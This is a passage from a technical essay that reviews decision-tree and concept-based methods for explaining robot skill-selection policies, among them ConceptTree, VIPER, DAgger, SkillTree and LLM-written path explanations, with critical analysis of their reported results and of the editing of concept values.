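and selects the skill with the highest. Here c_k is the value of concept k, w_{a,k} is its weight for the skill, and b_a is a constant. The classifier comes from *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), which fits it with the elastic net. This method adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss:

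λ [ (1 − α)/2 × Σ w² + α × Σ |w| ]

The second sum drives weak weights to exactly zero. With a very large λ every weight is zero, and lowering λ step by step produces a series of classifiers from the sparsest to the densest.

These are the average completion rates with history, in per cent, with standard deviations across the seeds. The maximum depth of the tree was 7.

| Method | Fruits-Snacks | Heat-Bread | Cola | Coffee |
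|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM policy | 43.1 ± 2.8 | 68.0 ± 2.4 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 5.5 ± 2.2 |
| Label-free CBM | 34.4 ± 9.3 | 11.7 ± 3.6 | 35.8 ± 4.1 | 13.5 ± 3.0 |
| VLG-CBM | 56.4 ± 17.2 | 28.9 ± 3.3 | 24.7 ± 5.6 | 17.1 ± 4.2 |
| Sparse linear classifier | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 79.7 ± 3.9 | 87.3 ± 2.2 | 18.2 ± 6.1 |
| ConceptTree | 94.9 ± 6.2 | 84.6 ± 4.6 | 95.1 ± 4.5 | 37.1 ± 17.4 |

The tree did best on three tasks and the linear classifier on Fruits-Snacks. Both were far ahead of the other two concept-based methods on every task except Coffee, where the linear classifier was barely ahead. Differences in the concept labels probably explain most of that gap.

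Completion rates can make a policy look worse than it is, because a policy gets no credit for steps after its first mistake. In an eleven-step episode, a policy that errs only at the first step scores 0, while one that errs only at the last scores 91 per cent. If every choice had the same chance of being right, the Coffee results would mean that the tree chose correctly about 82 per cent of the time and the linear classifier about 67 per cent.

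The comparison with the linear classifier is weak support for Wen and colleagues' conclusion that "structured reasoning over concepts is critical" for choosing skills. If we treat the seeds as independent, the tree's lead is 3.5 times its standard error on Cola, 2.3 times on Coffee and 1.8 times on Heat-Bread, so only the lead on Cola is clear. The seeds also change only the training, not the test episodes, so these standard errors don't include how much the results would vary in new scenes.

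Some episodes also seem to be missing from the Fruits-Snacks figures. Ten episodes of nine choices with five seeds make 450 choices, but no whole number out of 450 gives the reported 94.92 per cent. The figures fit seven episodes for the tree and the linear classifier and eight for the other methods.

Heat-Bread doesn't need a tree in principle either, because a linear classifier with accurate concept values would make all seven choices correctly. In the four-test tree, each skill goes with one combination of the two door readings. The classifier can give a skill one point for each reading that matches its combination and subtract one for each that doesn't. Skills whose combination matches both readings score 2, and all others score at most 0. A small extra weight on "bread on counter" decides between the two ways of moving the bread.

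The linear classifier's perfect score on Fruits-Snacks may have to do with redundancy. That task uses nine skills once each, so a tree needs at least eight tests to give each skill a leaf. The trained trees had exactly eight, and their average path of 3.23 tests was almost the shortest possible, 3.22. In such a tree, one misread value can be enough to lead to the wrong skill, whereas the linear classifier uses a weighted sum over some sixteen values and can often still choose the right one.

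### A short path or a weighted sum

Wen and colleagues also compared the two as explanations, again with a maximum depth of 7:

| Task | Tests per path | Tests in whole tree | Nonzero weights per skill | Nonzero weights in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits-Snacks | 3.2 | 8.0 | 15.7 | 143.0 |
| Heat-Bread | 3.8 | 12.6 | 19.0 | 95.6 |
| Cola | 4.1 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 119.2 |
| Coffee | 5.8 | 55.4 | 18.7 | 152.2 |

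To explain a single choice, an engineer needs either one path through the tree or the classifier's weights for the chosen skill, so it would be unfair to compare the path's length with all the weights in the classifier. For Heat-Bread, the fair comparison is between 4 tests and 19 weighted values. To find out why the robot closed the door instead of opening it, the engineer would need the weights for both skills. The whole tree is also smaller than the whole classifier, by a factor of about 18 for Fruits-Snacks but less than 3 for Coffee.

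However, the linear classifier in this comparison was hardly sparse. With history, Heat-Bread has 22 inputs and five skills, so there are 110 possible weights, and 87 per cent of them were nonzero. For the other tasks, the share was between 45 and 61 per cent. Oikarinen and colleagues had tuned the classifier to 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. That is sparse for the hundreds or thousands of concepts in most of their models, but it would not remove any weights for a robot with 22 inputs.

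A fairer comparison would limit the classifier to about as many weights per skill as the tree has tests per path. Srivastava and colleagues propose this kind of limit for image classifiers. They compare models that average five nonzero weights per class, few enough for a person to inspect them all.

Wen and colleagues tested the trained classifier with only its most important concepts, masking the rest. To recover its completion rate, it needed nearly all 11 concepts for Heat-Bread and about 12 of 14 for Cola, but only 7 for Fruits-Snacks. But removing concepts after training underestimates what a small classifier can do. When Srivastava and colleagues cut three earlier models to the five largest weights per class, between 49 and 98 per cent of the models' decisions changed. Only 0.12 per cent changed for their own model, which was trained with that limit. Until somebody trains the robot's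 linear classifier under such a limit, it remains unclear how much of the tree's advantage in brevity comes from its structure.

The experiment by Srivastava and colleagues also gives a reason not to show an engineer only the top few contributions of a dense classifier, because the omitted terms may have decided the choice. A decision path includes every test that influenced the choice, and each of those tests was necessary to reach the leaf.

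A tree can be overfit even when the path behind a decision is short. The Coffee trees contain 55 tests on average, and the training data contain 55 moments of choice (five runs of eleven steps). With about one test per moment, many of the tests probably fit chance details of those runs. This would help explain why the completion rate varied so much between seeds, but an engineer who reads a single path of six tests would not notice the overfitting.

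### What a fixed order leaves untested

Each of the four tasks has one correct order of skills, which is the same in training and in every test episode. A program that counted steps and ignored the camera would therefore score 100 per cent on all four. None of the methods received a step number, so a high completion rate shows that the policy can recognise the stage of the task from images, even with different lighting and object positions, but not that it recognises what makes a skill appropriate.

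The four-test tree for Heat-Bread illustrates the difference. With accurate readings, it would score perfectly in this evaluation, but it would still fail if somebody left the microwave open before the robot started. The first scene also counts as the previous scene, so both door readings are "open" and the tree selects "close the microwave". At the next step, the door is closed and was previously open, so the robot sets the switch and heats an empty microwave.

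The experimenters had the robot carry out the correct skill after every wrong choice, so it never had to recover from its own mistakes. This let them observe later choices in the same episode, but the completion rate ignores those choices. It measures how far each policy followed the expert, not how often it finished the task. Someone deciding whether to let the robot run alone would want to know whether it can recover from a mistake such as putting the bread on the plate while it is still cold.

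The fixed order can also penalise sensible choices. In Fruits-Snacks, the robot has to put the mango in the fridge first, then the lemon, then the orange. Putting the lemon first would be just as good, but it counts as an error and ends the run with a score of 11 per cent. The methods that learned from demonstrations could learn the order from them. Unless its task description gave the order, the VLM policy could only guess it, so its low score is weak evidence of how well a VLM understands the scene.

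Some of these gaps would take little work to close. The experimenters could start episodes in the middle of a task, move an object between two skills, or leave a wrong choice uncorrected and see what the robot does next. They could also count any order of skills that reaches the goal as correct. When the policy is a tree, engineers can search for risky cases before using the robot by listing the combinations of concepts that lead to each skill and looking for scenes in which that skill would be wrong.

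Srivastava and colleagues used a second useful control, a concept layer with random weights. A linear classifier using only five weights per class on its 512 outputs classified 68.9 per cent of bird photographs correctly, compared with 75.8 per cent for their trained concepts and 53.5 per cent for those of Oikarinen and colleagues. ConceptTree has far fewer outputs to choose from, but its tasks also have far fewer scenes to tell apart. If a tree over random outputs followed the expert nearly as well, the completion rate would be poor evidence that the tree's success depends on the named concepts.

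### Trees trained by reinforcement learning

A tree can learn from rewards instead of imitating an expert. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* presents iTRACE, a method for doing this. iTRACE also automates the step from images to features. Some features are numbers, such as a position, and others are yes-or-no statements, like the concepts of the bread task.

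GPT-4o first lists the features that matter for a decision, given a description of the task and some example images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes code that computes these features from object outlines supplied by a separate segmentation model. The researchers request the code 50 times, discard programs that crash or always give the same output, and keep the program whose outputs agree with those of the most other programs. This code is far too slow for reinforcement learning, so the researchers train a small image network to reproduce its results. In one of the three test environments, the code took 308 seconds to process 128 images, while the network took 0.014 seconds.

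The network agreed with the code on 97 to 100 per cent of the yes-or-no features in BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent has to reach a red ball, but the code itself may be wrong. The vote that selected it offers limited reassurance, because 74 per cent of the BabyAI programs gave constant outputs and the winning group contained only two of the 50. The researchers attribute the low agreement among the programs mainly to different ways of scaling distances. As with ConceptTree's labels, only a comparison with human judgments would show whether the features match their names.

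Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by small steps in the direction that increases the reward. This requires a gradient, but a yes-or-no test has none, since a tiny change in the threshold usually changes nothing. During training, iTRACE therefore calculates the gradient as if each test gave a graded answer:

y = σ(α(w x_k − b))

Here x_k is the feature the test uses, w and b together set the threshold, and α controls how sharply the answer changes near it. The choice of feature is also learned through a smooth approximation. When the trained policy runs, each test uses a single feature and gives a yes or no answer.

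The training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), can improve all the tests together, whereas the growing procedure fixes each test before it considers the next. However, each leaf of an iTRACE tree contains a short linear formula for every action rather than the name of a single action, and the policy draws its action from the resulting probabilities. A complete explanation therefore consists of a path and the formulas at its end, so it combines the two kinds of explanation compared above.

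The researchers tested iTRACE on BabyAI, the Atari game Skiing and a simulated motorway, with five random seeds for each. They report that the trees scored higher than an ordinary neural network with the same features in all three, and came close to a network trained directly on the images. A large enough neural network can represent practically any rule that a tree can, so the trees probably scored higher than the network with the same features because PPO trained them better, not because they could express more. The comparison with the image-trained network is more useful to someone considering a tree, because it suggests that in these simple environments the named features left out little of the information needed to choose actions.

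They did not test directly whether people could interpret the trees. They treat performance as a sign that the features are meaningful, which is unsafe because of leakage. On the readability of such trees, they cite an earlier study with people. Their examples are at least easy to follow. In one, the tests show a wall to the left, no wall in front and the ball further ahead, so the agent moves forward.

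iTRACE has not controlled a robot arm, but its way of training addresses a weakness of ConceptTree's data. A policy that learns from rewards acts on its own choices and has to continue from whatever they lead to. The bread robot would meet the open microwave at the start of a run and the cold loaf on the plate, provided that the training episodes allowed them, and it would lose reward for handling them badly. It would also have to make these mistakes many times before it improved, so the training would almost certainly have to take place in a simulator.

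## Copying a trained policy into a tree

Builders who have a neural network that selects skills well may want a tree that makes the same selections. They can fit a tree to the network's recorded choices, but the records cover only situations that arose while the network was choosing skills.

### How one error leads to more

Suppose the copied tree takes the bread out of the microwave before heating it. The camera then shows an open door and bread on the plate, as it does at the end of a normal run, so the tree closes the door and the bread stays cold. The network might have put the bread back, but the records won't include that choice if the network never took the bread out cold.

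Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how errors can accumulate when a copy is trained only on situations the original visits. Let ε be the probability that the copy errs in such a situation, and T the number of choices in a run. If the copy met only such situations, it would make Tε errors on average. But one error can lead to a situation for which the copy has no examples, and in the worst case every later choice is also wrong. The average number of errors can then grow as fast as T²ε.

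For example, if a copy errs 5 per cent of the time in familiar situations and every choice after its first error is also wrong, it makes an average of 1.3 wrong choices in a run of seven and 81 in a run of 100. If an error did not affect later choices, the averages would be 0.35 and 5.

More records of the same kind don't help. Ross and colleagues used a person's driving to train a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game. It kept falling off the track no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the copy never learned what to do when pressed against one and often got stuck there.

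### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the copy make its mistakes during training:

1. Run the original policy, record its choices and train a first copy on them.
2. Run the copy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the original what it would have chosen in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new copy on all the data so far, and return to step 2.

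After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm keeps the copy that does best in validation. In the kart game, the controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

With DAgger, the extra cost grows as uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the original takes over afterwards. If the original can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the run. But u can be as large as T when one error ruins everything that follows, and the guarantee is then no better than before. The proof also assumes a type of learning algorithm that excludes ordinary decision trees, so DAgger is still sensible for trees but the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

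Step 3 takes a lot of work when the original is a person but little when it is a network, which needs only the recorded image. On a real robot, step 2 is the demanding one, because somebody has to let a half-trained tree control the robot as it handles the bread and the microwave.

DAgger can't help if the tree is unable to express the policy. If the network distinguishes hot bread from cold by the position of the switch and the tree has no concept for that position, further rounds only add contradictory examples. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) argues more generally that copying produces poor trees when a tree can't approximate the original policy well.

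The choice of situations also depends on what the tree is for. A tree that will run the robot needs examples from the situations its own decisions lead to. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, the examples should start with the network's own runs and the unusual situations an engineer may ask about.

*TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) uses only such recordings, without access to the policy's internals. It builds a tree that groups situations that are similar in how the agent acts, what rewards it can expect and how the situation changes next. It also records how often the agent moves from one group to another. For the bread robot, a leaf could then show both the chosen skill and the situation that usually follows. Bewley and Lawry acknowledge that observing an agent's behaviour from outside can give only a limited understanding of it.

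### VIPER's weighting of costly mistakes

DAgger treats every disagreement between the copy and the original as equally bad. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example where this leads it to select the worse policy. The example is essentially a corridor with a large reward behind a door near the left end and a slightly smaller reward at the right end. The original walks left and takes the door. A copy that always walks left disagrees with the original only at the door, but it walks past and earns nothing. DAgger still selects it over a copy that always walks right, which disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward.

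Their method, VIPER, follows DAgger's loop but gives each situation s a weight:

w(s) = V\*(s) − min over a of Q\*(s, a)

V\*(s) is the expected total reward if the robot follows the original policy from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first and then follows that policy. The weight of a state is therefore the most reward the robot could lose by choosing the wrong action there. In each round, VIPER draws a new training set from the collected data, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and trains an ordinary decision tree on it.

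Suppose again that finishing the bread task earns 1, each further skill multiplies the reward by 0.9, and putting cold bread on the plate ruins the task. Before step 3, when the cold bread is in the open microwave, V\* is 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and the worst choice is worth 0, so the weight is 0.66. If the worst choice before step 1 only wastes the time of two skills, the weight there is 0.9⁶ − 0.9⁸, or 0.10. The tree then trains on about six and a half times as many examples from before step 3 as from before step 1.

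The weighting made trees much smaller. On the Atari game Pong, with seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still don't balance size and performance as well as possible.

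A tree can be smaller and earn more reward without being a better explanation of the network. Suppose the network always puts the lemon in the fridge before the mango, although either order works equally well and no other choice does much harm. The weight is then close to zero, so VIPER may produce a tree that doesn't copy this order. An engineer who consults the tree to learn why the robot took the lemon first may find a path that leads to the mango.

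The weights are also harder to obtain for a network that learned from demonstrations, because it has no Q-values. For networks trained by certain kinds of reinforcement learning, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability the network gives each action. A network trained on demonstrations also gives probabilities, but it may give a skill a low probability only because the expert never used it in that situation, even if it would have worked about as well.

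### SkillTree's numbered skills

These methods copy policies that choose an action at every moment, so a long task needs a large tree. SkillTree (Wen et al., AAAI 2025), which came before ConceptTree, reduces this problem by having the tree choose among a few skills. It learns the skills from recordings of a simulated robot arm, so nobody defines them in advance.

The first stage cuts the recordings into short segments of equal length. An encoder network turns each segment into a list of numbers, z, and the system replaces z with the nearest entry in a codebook, a table of 16 such lists (8 in one environment). A second network predicts the recorded movements from that entry and the current state. Training adjusts both networks and the codebook together. After training, each entry stands for one skill, and the second network is the low-level policy that carries it out.

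In the second stage, a soft decision tree learns to choose skills by reinforcement learning. Each test computes the probability of going left as

σ(w · x + b)

where x is the whole observation, w holds one weight per number in it, and b is a constant. Each leaf holds a probability for every skill. Like iTRACE's graded tests, these probabilities allow training by gradients. The objective is

E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ − α KL(π(k | s) ‖ p(k | s)) ]

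The first term is the discounted reward. The second is a penalty that grows as the tree's skill probabilities π move away from p, the probabilities of each skill in similar states in the recordings. Without this penalty, the robot would start by trying skills at random and rarely earn the reward, which comes only when it completes a subtask.

The soft tree is hard to read. It has 63 tests and 64 leaves, and in the simulated kitchen each test has a weight for each of the 60 numbers in the observation, which makes 3,780 weights in total. The third stage therefore copies the soft tree into an ordinary one, in which each test uses a single number. Wen and colleagues run the soft tree for 1,000 episodes, record its choices and fit an ordinary tree to them with a maximum depth of 6. In a variant with data cleaning, they keep only the more successful episodes. For the kitchen and for CALVIN, another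 simulated environment, those are the episodes with more than two completed subtasks.

The table gives the average number of completed subtasks. The kitchen and CALVIN tasks have four subtasks each, which the robot must complete in order. In Kitchen MKBL, these are the microwave, the kettle, the bottom burner and the light. SPiRL is a neural network that chooses from a continuous range of skills, and plain CART is an ordinary tree fitted to SPiRL's choices.

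| Method | Kitchen MKBL | Kitchen MLSH | CALVIN | Office | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiRL | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.77 | 1.48 | none |
| Plain CART | 2.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 949 to 998 |
| SkillTree, soft | 2.90 | 2.58 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 64 |
| SkillTree, copied | 3.06 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.00 | 64 |
| SkillTree, copied from cleaned data | 3.25 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 64 |

On Kitchen MKBL, SkillTree's final tree scored 3.25 with 64 leaves, compared with 3.08 for SPiRL and 2.11 for plain CART with 987 leaves. The difference from SPiRL is smaller than the standard deviation of either score (0.70 and 0.46), so the two are about equal. Plain CART scored much lower, but it had a harder task because it had to reproduce lists of continuous numbers, while SkillTree's final tree only picks one of 16 options.

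SkillTree's copying step works with a single batch of recordings, without DAgger's loop. This is probably partly because each skill lasts several time steps, so a run contains fewer choices and errors have fewer chances to build up. The soft tree also samples skills from the leaf's probabilities, which makes the recordings more varied.

### What a numbered skill does

A path that ends in "skill 11" is useful as an explanation only if the reader knows what skill 11 does. To find out what each skill does, Wen and colleagues made the robot use one skill for a whole episode and counted how often it completed each subtask. They repeated this for all 16 skills in Kitchen MKBL to get each skill's success rate on each subtask, and found that different skills tended to complete different subtasks. They also plotted the skills chosen during a successful episode, in which the tree often chose the same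 skill several times in a row until the robot finished a subtask.

A skill that opens the microwave in most trials when run alone can reasonably be named "open the microwave". This method works less well for a skill that is useful only after another one. For example, a skill that lifts the arm clear of the kettle would complete no subtask on its own, so it would look useless. A skill that completes several subtasks is also hard to name.

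The tests along the path also need translating, because they use numbers such as the position of one of the arm's joints, which a person can't check by looking at the scene. Wen and colleagues show a tree with a depth of 3 that still completed 3.03 subtasks on average. It has at most eight leaves, so it uses at most half of the 16 skills. A person could memorize the whole tree and still not know what state of the kitchen a path describes. ConceptTree avoids both problems by using named concepts and named skills, but it needs labels for the concepts and the skills.

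This tree does not use the last 30 numbers of the observation, which describe the task rather than the scene. Wen and colleagues take this as a good sign, but if those numbers are the same in every episode, no tree would use them, because testing them could not split the data.

### When the copy is better than the original

On CALVIN, the soft tree completed 1.90 subtasks on average, and the tree copied from its cleaned data completed 3.00. The second tree can't be an accurate copy of the first, because if both chose skills with the same probabilities in every situation, their average scores would be the same apart from chance.

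The improvement probably has two sources. An ordinary tree always selects the most common skill in a leaf, whereas the soft tree sometimes draws an unlikely one, which may explain the rise to 2.42 without cleaning. Cleaning then removes the episodes in which the soft tree did badly, so the new tree imitates only its successes.

This helps builders who want a good controller, and they can run the new tree in place of the soft tree. But an engineer who wants to know why the soft tree failed would be looking at a tree fitted to data with the worst failures removed.

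A copy can also have faults that the original lacks. Bastani and colleagues copied a network that played a simplified Pong into a tree of 31 nodes, which also played perfectly in 50 test runs. They then used a program that checks logical formulas to test whether the tree could ever lose. They found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss. The original network did not fail in that case. The tree's structure made the fault easy to repair by adding one test at the top, but someone who had read the tree as a description of the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network.

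### Trees too large to read

Copies of complex policies tend to be large. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied the policies of simulated drones that search a grid for targets and exchange messages. With five drones, they obtained these results for different maximum depths:

| Maximum depth | Agreement with the network |
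|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% |
| 12 | 95.4% |
| 15 | 97.9% |
| 20 | 98.3% |

At depth 15, each drone's tree has about 1,800 tests, and at depth 20 about 4,200. At ten seconds per test, reading one drone's depth-15 tree would take five hours, and the reader would remember little of the beginning by the end. Bastani and colleagues' tree for a simulated two-legged runner was larger still, with 9,757 nodes.

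A single path is much shorter than the whole tree, but paths also get longer as the tree grows. In a tree with about 1,800 leaves, the paths must average nearly eleven tests if every leaf counts equally. ConceptTree's paths averaged between three and six tests.

Farooq and Iqbal say their full trees are for a computer to check. For human auditors, they suggest extracting parts of 8 to 15 nodes by tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. This is a reasonable way to inspect a known danger, but it would not reveal a bad rule in a part of the tree that nobody extracted.

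Although the tree usually agrees with the network, a drone makes up to 200 choices per episode, so a disagreement rate of 2.1 per cent can mean about four different choices per drone. Farooq and Iqbal multiply the same two numbers to derive a worst-case bound. They call it vacuous because it allows the network's probability of a collision to exceed the tree's by 4.2, and no probability can exceed 1. In simulation, the collision rates were similar, at 0.2 per cent for the network and 0.3 per cent for the tree, but the network captured all the targets in 48.2 per cent of episodes and the tree in 43.8 per cent.

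### Features that fit the policy

A tree's inputs affect its size as much as the training method does. Each test uses only one input, so if the right action depends on a combination of two, the tree needs many small tests to approximate a diagonal boundary in steps.

Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, demonstrate one solution on a simulated cart that balances a pole. A pole that leans to the right is less of a problem if it is already swinging back. They therefore gave the tree an extra input called pole urgency:

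urgency = θ + K ω

Here θ is the pole's angle, ω is how fast the angle changes, and K is a constant. One test on urgency replaces many tests on θ and ω. They also added random noise to the network's actions while recording, so that the data included recoveries from near-falls. This is a simpler substitute for DAgger's loop, but the noise may not produce the same mistakes that the tree makes.

The resulting tree had a maximum depth of 7 and, like the network, kept the pole up in all 50 test episodes. But the network applied small, smooth forces, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and pushing right, which could wear out a real machine. Their scores were identical despite this difference. A tree that selects skills can't vibrate in the same way, but it could switch needlessly between two skills if a concept value stayed close to a threshold.

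Farooq and Iqbal found that with the drones' 14 raw observations, their depth-15 tree agreed with the network on 78.2 per cent of choices. Adding distances, message statistics and information about the task raised agreement to 97.9 per cent.

Such features can make a path easier to read, because "urgency is high" is easier to follow than a dozen tests on angle and speed. But the engineer invents these features. The pole-balancing network receives only the raw position, angle and speeds, and may never compute anything like urgency, even if a tree that uses urgency predicts its actions well.

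### From a path to a written explanation

A language model can turn a decision path into ordinary sentences. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) first uses DAgger to copy the agent's policy into a tree. To explain an action, the system writes out the tests on the path for the current situation as text and gives them to a language model, along with a description of the environment and some examples.

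The main test used a simulated rescue mission in a grid of rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed hand-written rules, so the true reason for each action was known. Some agents explored every room before clearing any rubble, while others cleared rubble as soon as they found it. In some situations, both kinds would take the same next step.

Given the decision path, GPT-4 identified the strategy of exploring agents in such situations in 18 of 20 cases. It was never right when it instead had examples of the agent's past behaviour or only the current situation. It assumed that the agent wanted to clear the rubble, as a sensible rescuer would. The path corrected this assumption because it included tests for unexplored rooms but none for rubble.

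The path was less useful for predicting the agent's next action. When a clearing agent was about to reach its immediate goal, GPT-4 predicted the following action correctly in 40 per cent of cases when given the path and 75 per cent when given examples of past behaviour. A path contains only the tests that led to the current action, so it gives little information about what the agent will do afterwards.

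Twenty-nine people also tried to predict the agents' next actions. They did better with explanations based on the path than with explanations based on past behaviour, the path written out as text, or no explanation. Explanations written by an expert worked about as well as those based on the path. But the participants could not reliably spot false statements in the explanations, so a fluent explanation may hide an error that would be visible in the path.

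This kind of written explanation can be wrong because the tree misrepresents the policy or because the language model misrepresents the tree. The experiment mostly tests for the second error, since its agents follow simple written rules that are easy to copy into a tree. A neural network may be harder to copy. Zhang and colleagues say there is no guarantee that the explanations reflect the agent's actual decision process. Their trees also need structured inputs, such as a list of unexplored rooms, and can't work from camera images.

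### Trees over concepts decoded from a network

For a policy that works from images, the structured inputs could come from inside the network. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (Chyung, Tsang and Liu, 2019) took such inputs from an image classifier without retraining its internal layers. The paper used ResNet-50 (a larger version of the image network in ConceptTree) and two sets of images.

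The first set had labels for concepts such as colours, materials and objects. For each concept, they trained a probe on the activations of one layer, using equal numbers of images with and without the concept, and kept the probes that were at least 75 per cent accurate. They then showed the network images of flowers, dogs, cars and people from the second set. For each image, they recorded each probe's yes-or-no output and the network's predicted class, then fitted a tree to these records. They did not use the correct class, because they wanted the tree to reproduce the network's answers, including the wrong ones.

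A tree with a maximum depth of 5 agreed with the network on 91.3 per cent of images. Its rules look sensible, classifying an image with a wheel as a car and one with an eyebrow but no wheel as a person. With all eight classes of the second set, agreement was lower and improved little beyond a depth of 10. In *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, Mutahar and Miller (2022) later built trees on concepts from another extraction method, and evaluated how well the trees matched the network and how meaningful they were to people.

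The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A trained classifier's activations contain so much information about the class that almost any set of yes-or-no readings from them will carry some of it. The "eyebrow" probe may respond to faces or skin instead, and the tree would work just as well. Replacing the probes with random directions, much as Srivastava and colleagues did with their concept layer, would show how much the agreement depends on the named concepts. Even an accurate eyebrow probe can't show that the network uses eyebrows to recognise people.

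A clear example of the same procedure for a robot policy is harder to find. ConceptTree comes close, but Wen and colleagues read their concepts from a network that had never controlled a robot, and they trained their tree on an expert's choices rather than a trained policy's. The methods that do examine the internals of robot policies don't produce a tree that predicts the next skill. Ahmed and colleagues combine decoded features in a linear formula to predict failure, and Wang and colleagues fit their trees to the responses of single neurons.

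An engineer could try this on the bread robot with existing methods. They would train probes for the eleven concepts on the policy's activations, record the probes' readings and the chosen skill each time the policy chose one, and fit a tree that predicts the skill from the readings. Ten runs give only seventy choices, so they would need many more runs, including some that start from unusual scenes. The probes would also have to be accurate. If each is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all the readings on a path of four tests are correct in only 81 per cent of cases.

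Decoded concepts could help an engineer locate the cause of an error better than labels that people assign to the images. When the policy opens a microwave that is already open, a person can see that the door is open and the bread is inside, but the network may not have registered both facts. If the probe for the bread outputs "no", the network may have failed to register the bread. If every probe is correct, the engineer has more reason to suspect the way the policy chooses a skill from the scene. As with any probe, the engineer could confirm either diagnosis only by changing the activations or the scene.

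## Reading a decision path and correcting a wrong choice

When a decision tree chooses the robot's skills, as in ConceptTree, an engineer can test a diagnosis with a concept edit, which means changing one concept value and following the tree's tests again. The engineer first has to decide which value to change, and a Heat-Bread tree with history has 22 concept values.

### Finding the value to edit

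Wen and colleagues use the structure of the tree to narrow the search:

1. Trace the path that the tree followed from the top to the wrong skill.
2. List every leaf that selects the right skill. There may be several.
3. Take the leaf whose path shares the longest stretch with the wrong path, counting from the top.
4. Find the last test that the two paths have in common. They part there because they give it different answers.
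5. Move the concept value in that test to the correct side of the threshold, leave all the other values alone, and follow the tests again.

In a tree with history, step 4 also shows whether the value comes from the current image or the previous one.

In the mistaken choice described at the start, both bread tests in the small three-test tree come out "no", and the tree selects "open the microwave". The only leaf that selects "close the microwave" is on the "yes" side of the first test, "bread inside microwave", so the two paths split there. The value for that test was 0.555, below the threshold of 0.578. When Wen and colleagues set it to 1.0, their trained tree selected "close the microwave".

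In a similar example from Fruits-Snacks, the robot selected "open the cabinet" when the cabinet was already open and the next step was to put a box of crackers in it. The value for "cabinet door open" was 0.20, below the threshold of 0.29. Changing that one value led the tree to the right skill.

### When one edit misleads or falls short

The procedure finds a value to edit even when all of the network's concept readings are correct. For example, if the microwave door is already open when the robot starts, the four-test tree for Heat-Bread selects "close the microwave" instead of "move the bread into the microwave". The paths to these two skills split at the test "door open one step earlier?", so an engineer following the procedure changes that reading to "closed". This edit makes the tree select the right skill, but it replaces a true reading with a false one.

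Before editing the value, the engineer should compare it with the camera image. If they agree, the rule is wrong, and the tree needs new examples, such as runs that start with the microwave open.

One edit may also not be enough. Before step 2 of Heat-Bread, the microwave is open and the bread is on the counter. If the network detects neither fact, the four-test tree selects "open the microwave". The procedure correctly identifies the door reading as wrong. But after the engineer corrects it, the tree then tests whether the bread is on the counter, gets the wrong answer, and selects "move the bread onto the plate". The engineer then has to repeat the procedure for this new mistake.

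Related concepts make this more likely. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that in earlier concept models, correcting one concept doesn't correct others that usually change with it, and proposes a model that passes corrections on to them. ConceptTree has no such mechanism, so setting "bread inside microwave" to 1.0 leaves "object inside microwave" unchanged, and a later test on the old value could send the path to a wrong skill.

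The size of the edit can matter too. The Coffee trees have 55 tests on average but only 42 inputs, so they must test some inputs more than once. If a path tests the same value against 0.58 and later against 0.9, raising it to 0.6 can lead to a different skill than raising it to 1.0. Wen and colleagues use 1.0, which is sensible for a concept that is plainly true, but the network may not produce values that high for real images.

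### What a threshold means

Translating each test into a sentence is natural but can mislead. A "no" at the first test becomes "the bread is not inside the microwave", even when the value is 0.555, which a reader would take to mean that the bread is probably inside. In the cabinet example, a value of 0.30 would count as "open", although it suggests that the door is probably closed.

The two mistakes therefore differ, as a comparison with a threshold of 0.5 shows:

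| Concept | Value | Learned threshold | Answer in the tree | Answer at 0.5 | Camera image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread inside microwave | 0.555 | 0.578 | no | yes | yes |
| Cabinet door open | 0.20 | 0.29 | no | no | yes |

The network's value for the cabinet was wrong by any ordinary reading of the number. For the bread, Wen and colleagues say the value was too low, but one could equally say the threshold was too high. An accurate translation of the test would be "the network's value for 'bread inside microwave' is at most 0.578", which nobody can check by looking at the microwave.

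Learned thresholds also depend heavily on which examples are in the training data. Geurts and Wehenkel (2000), in *Investigation and Reduction of Discretization Variance in Decision Tree Induction*, drew many random samples from the same data and recorded the threshold the usual method chose each time. With 50 cases per sample, the thresholds for one input had a standard deviation of 91, more than half the input's own standard deviation of 170. With 2,000 cases it was still 37. They conclude that "we can not really trust the choice of attributes and thresholds". The Heat-Bread trees learn from 35 moments of choice, so a different set of five training runs could easily have put the bread threshold on the other side of 0.555.

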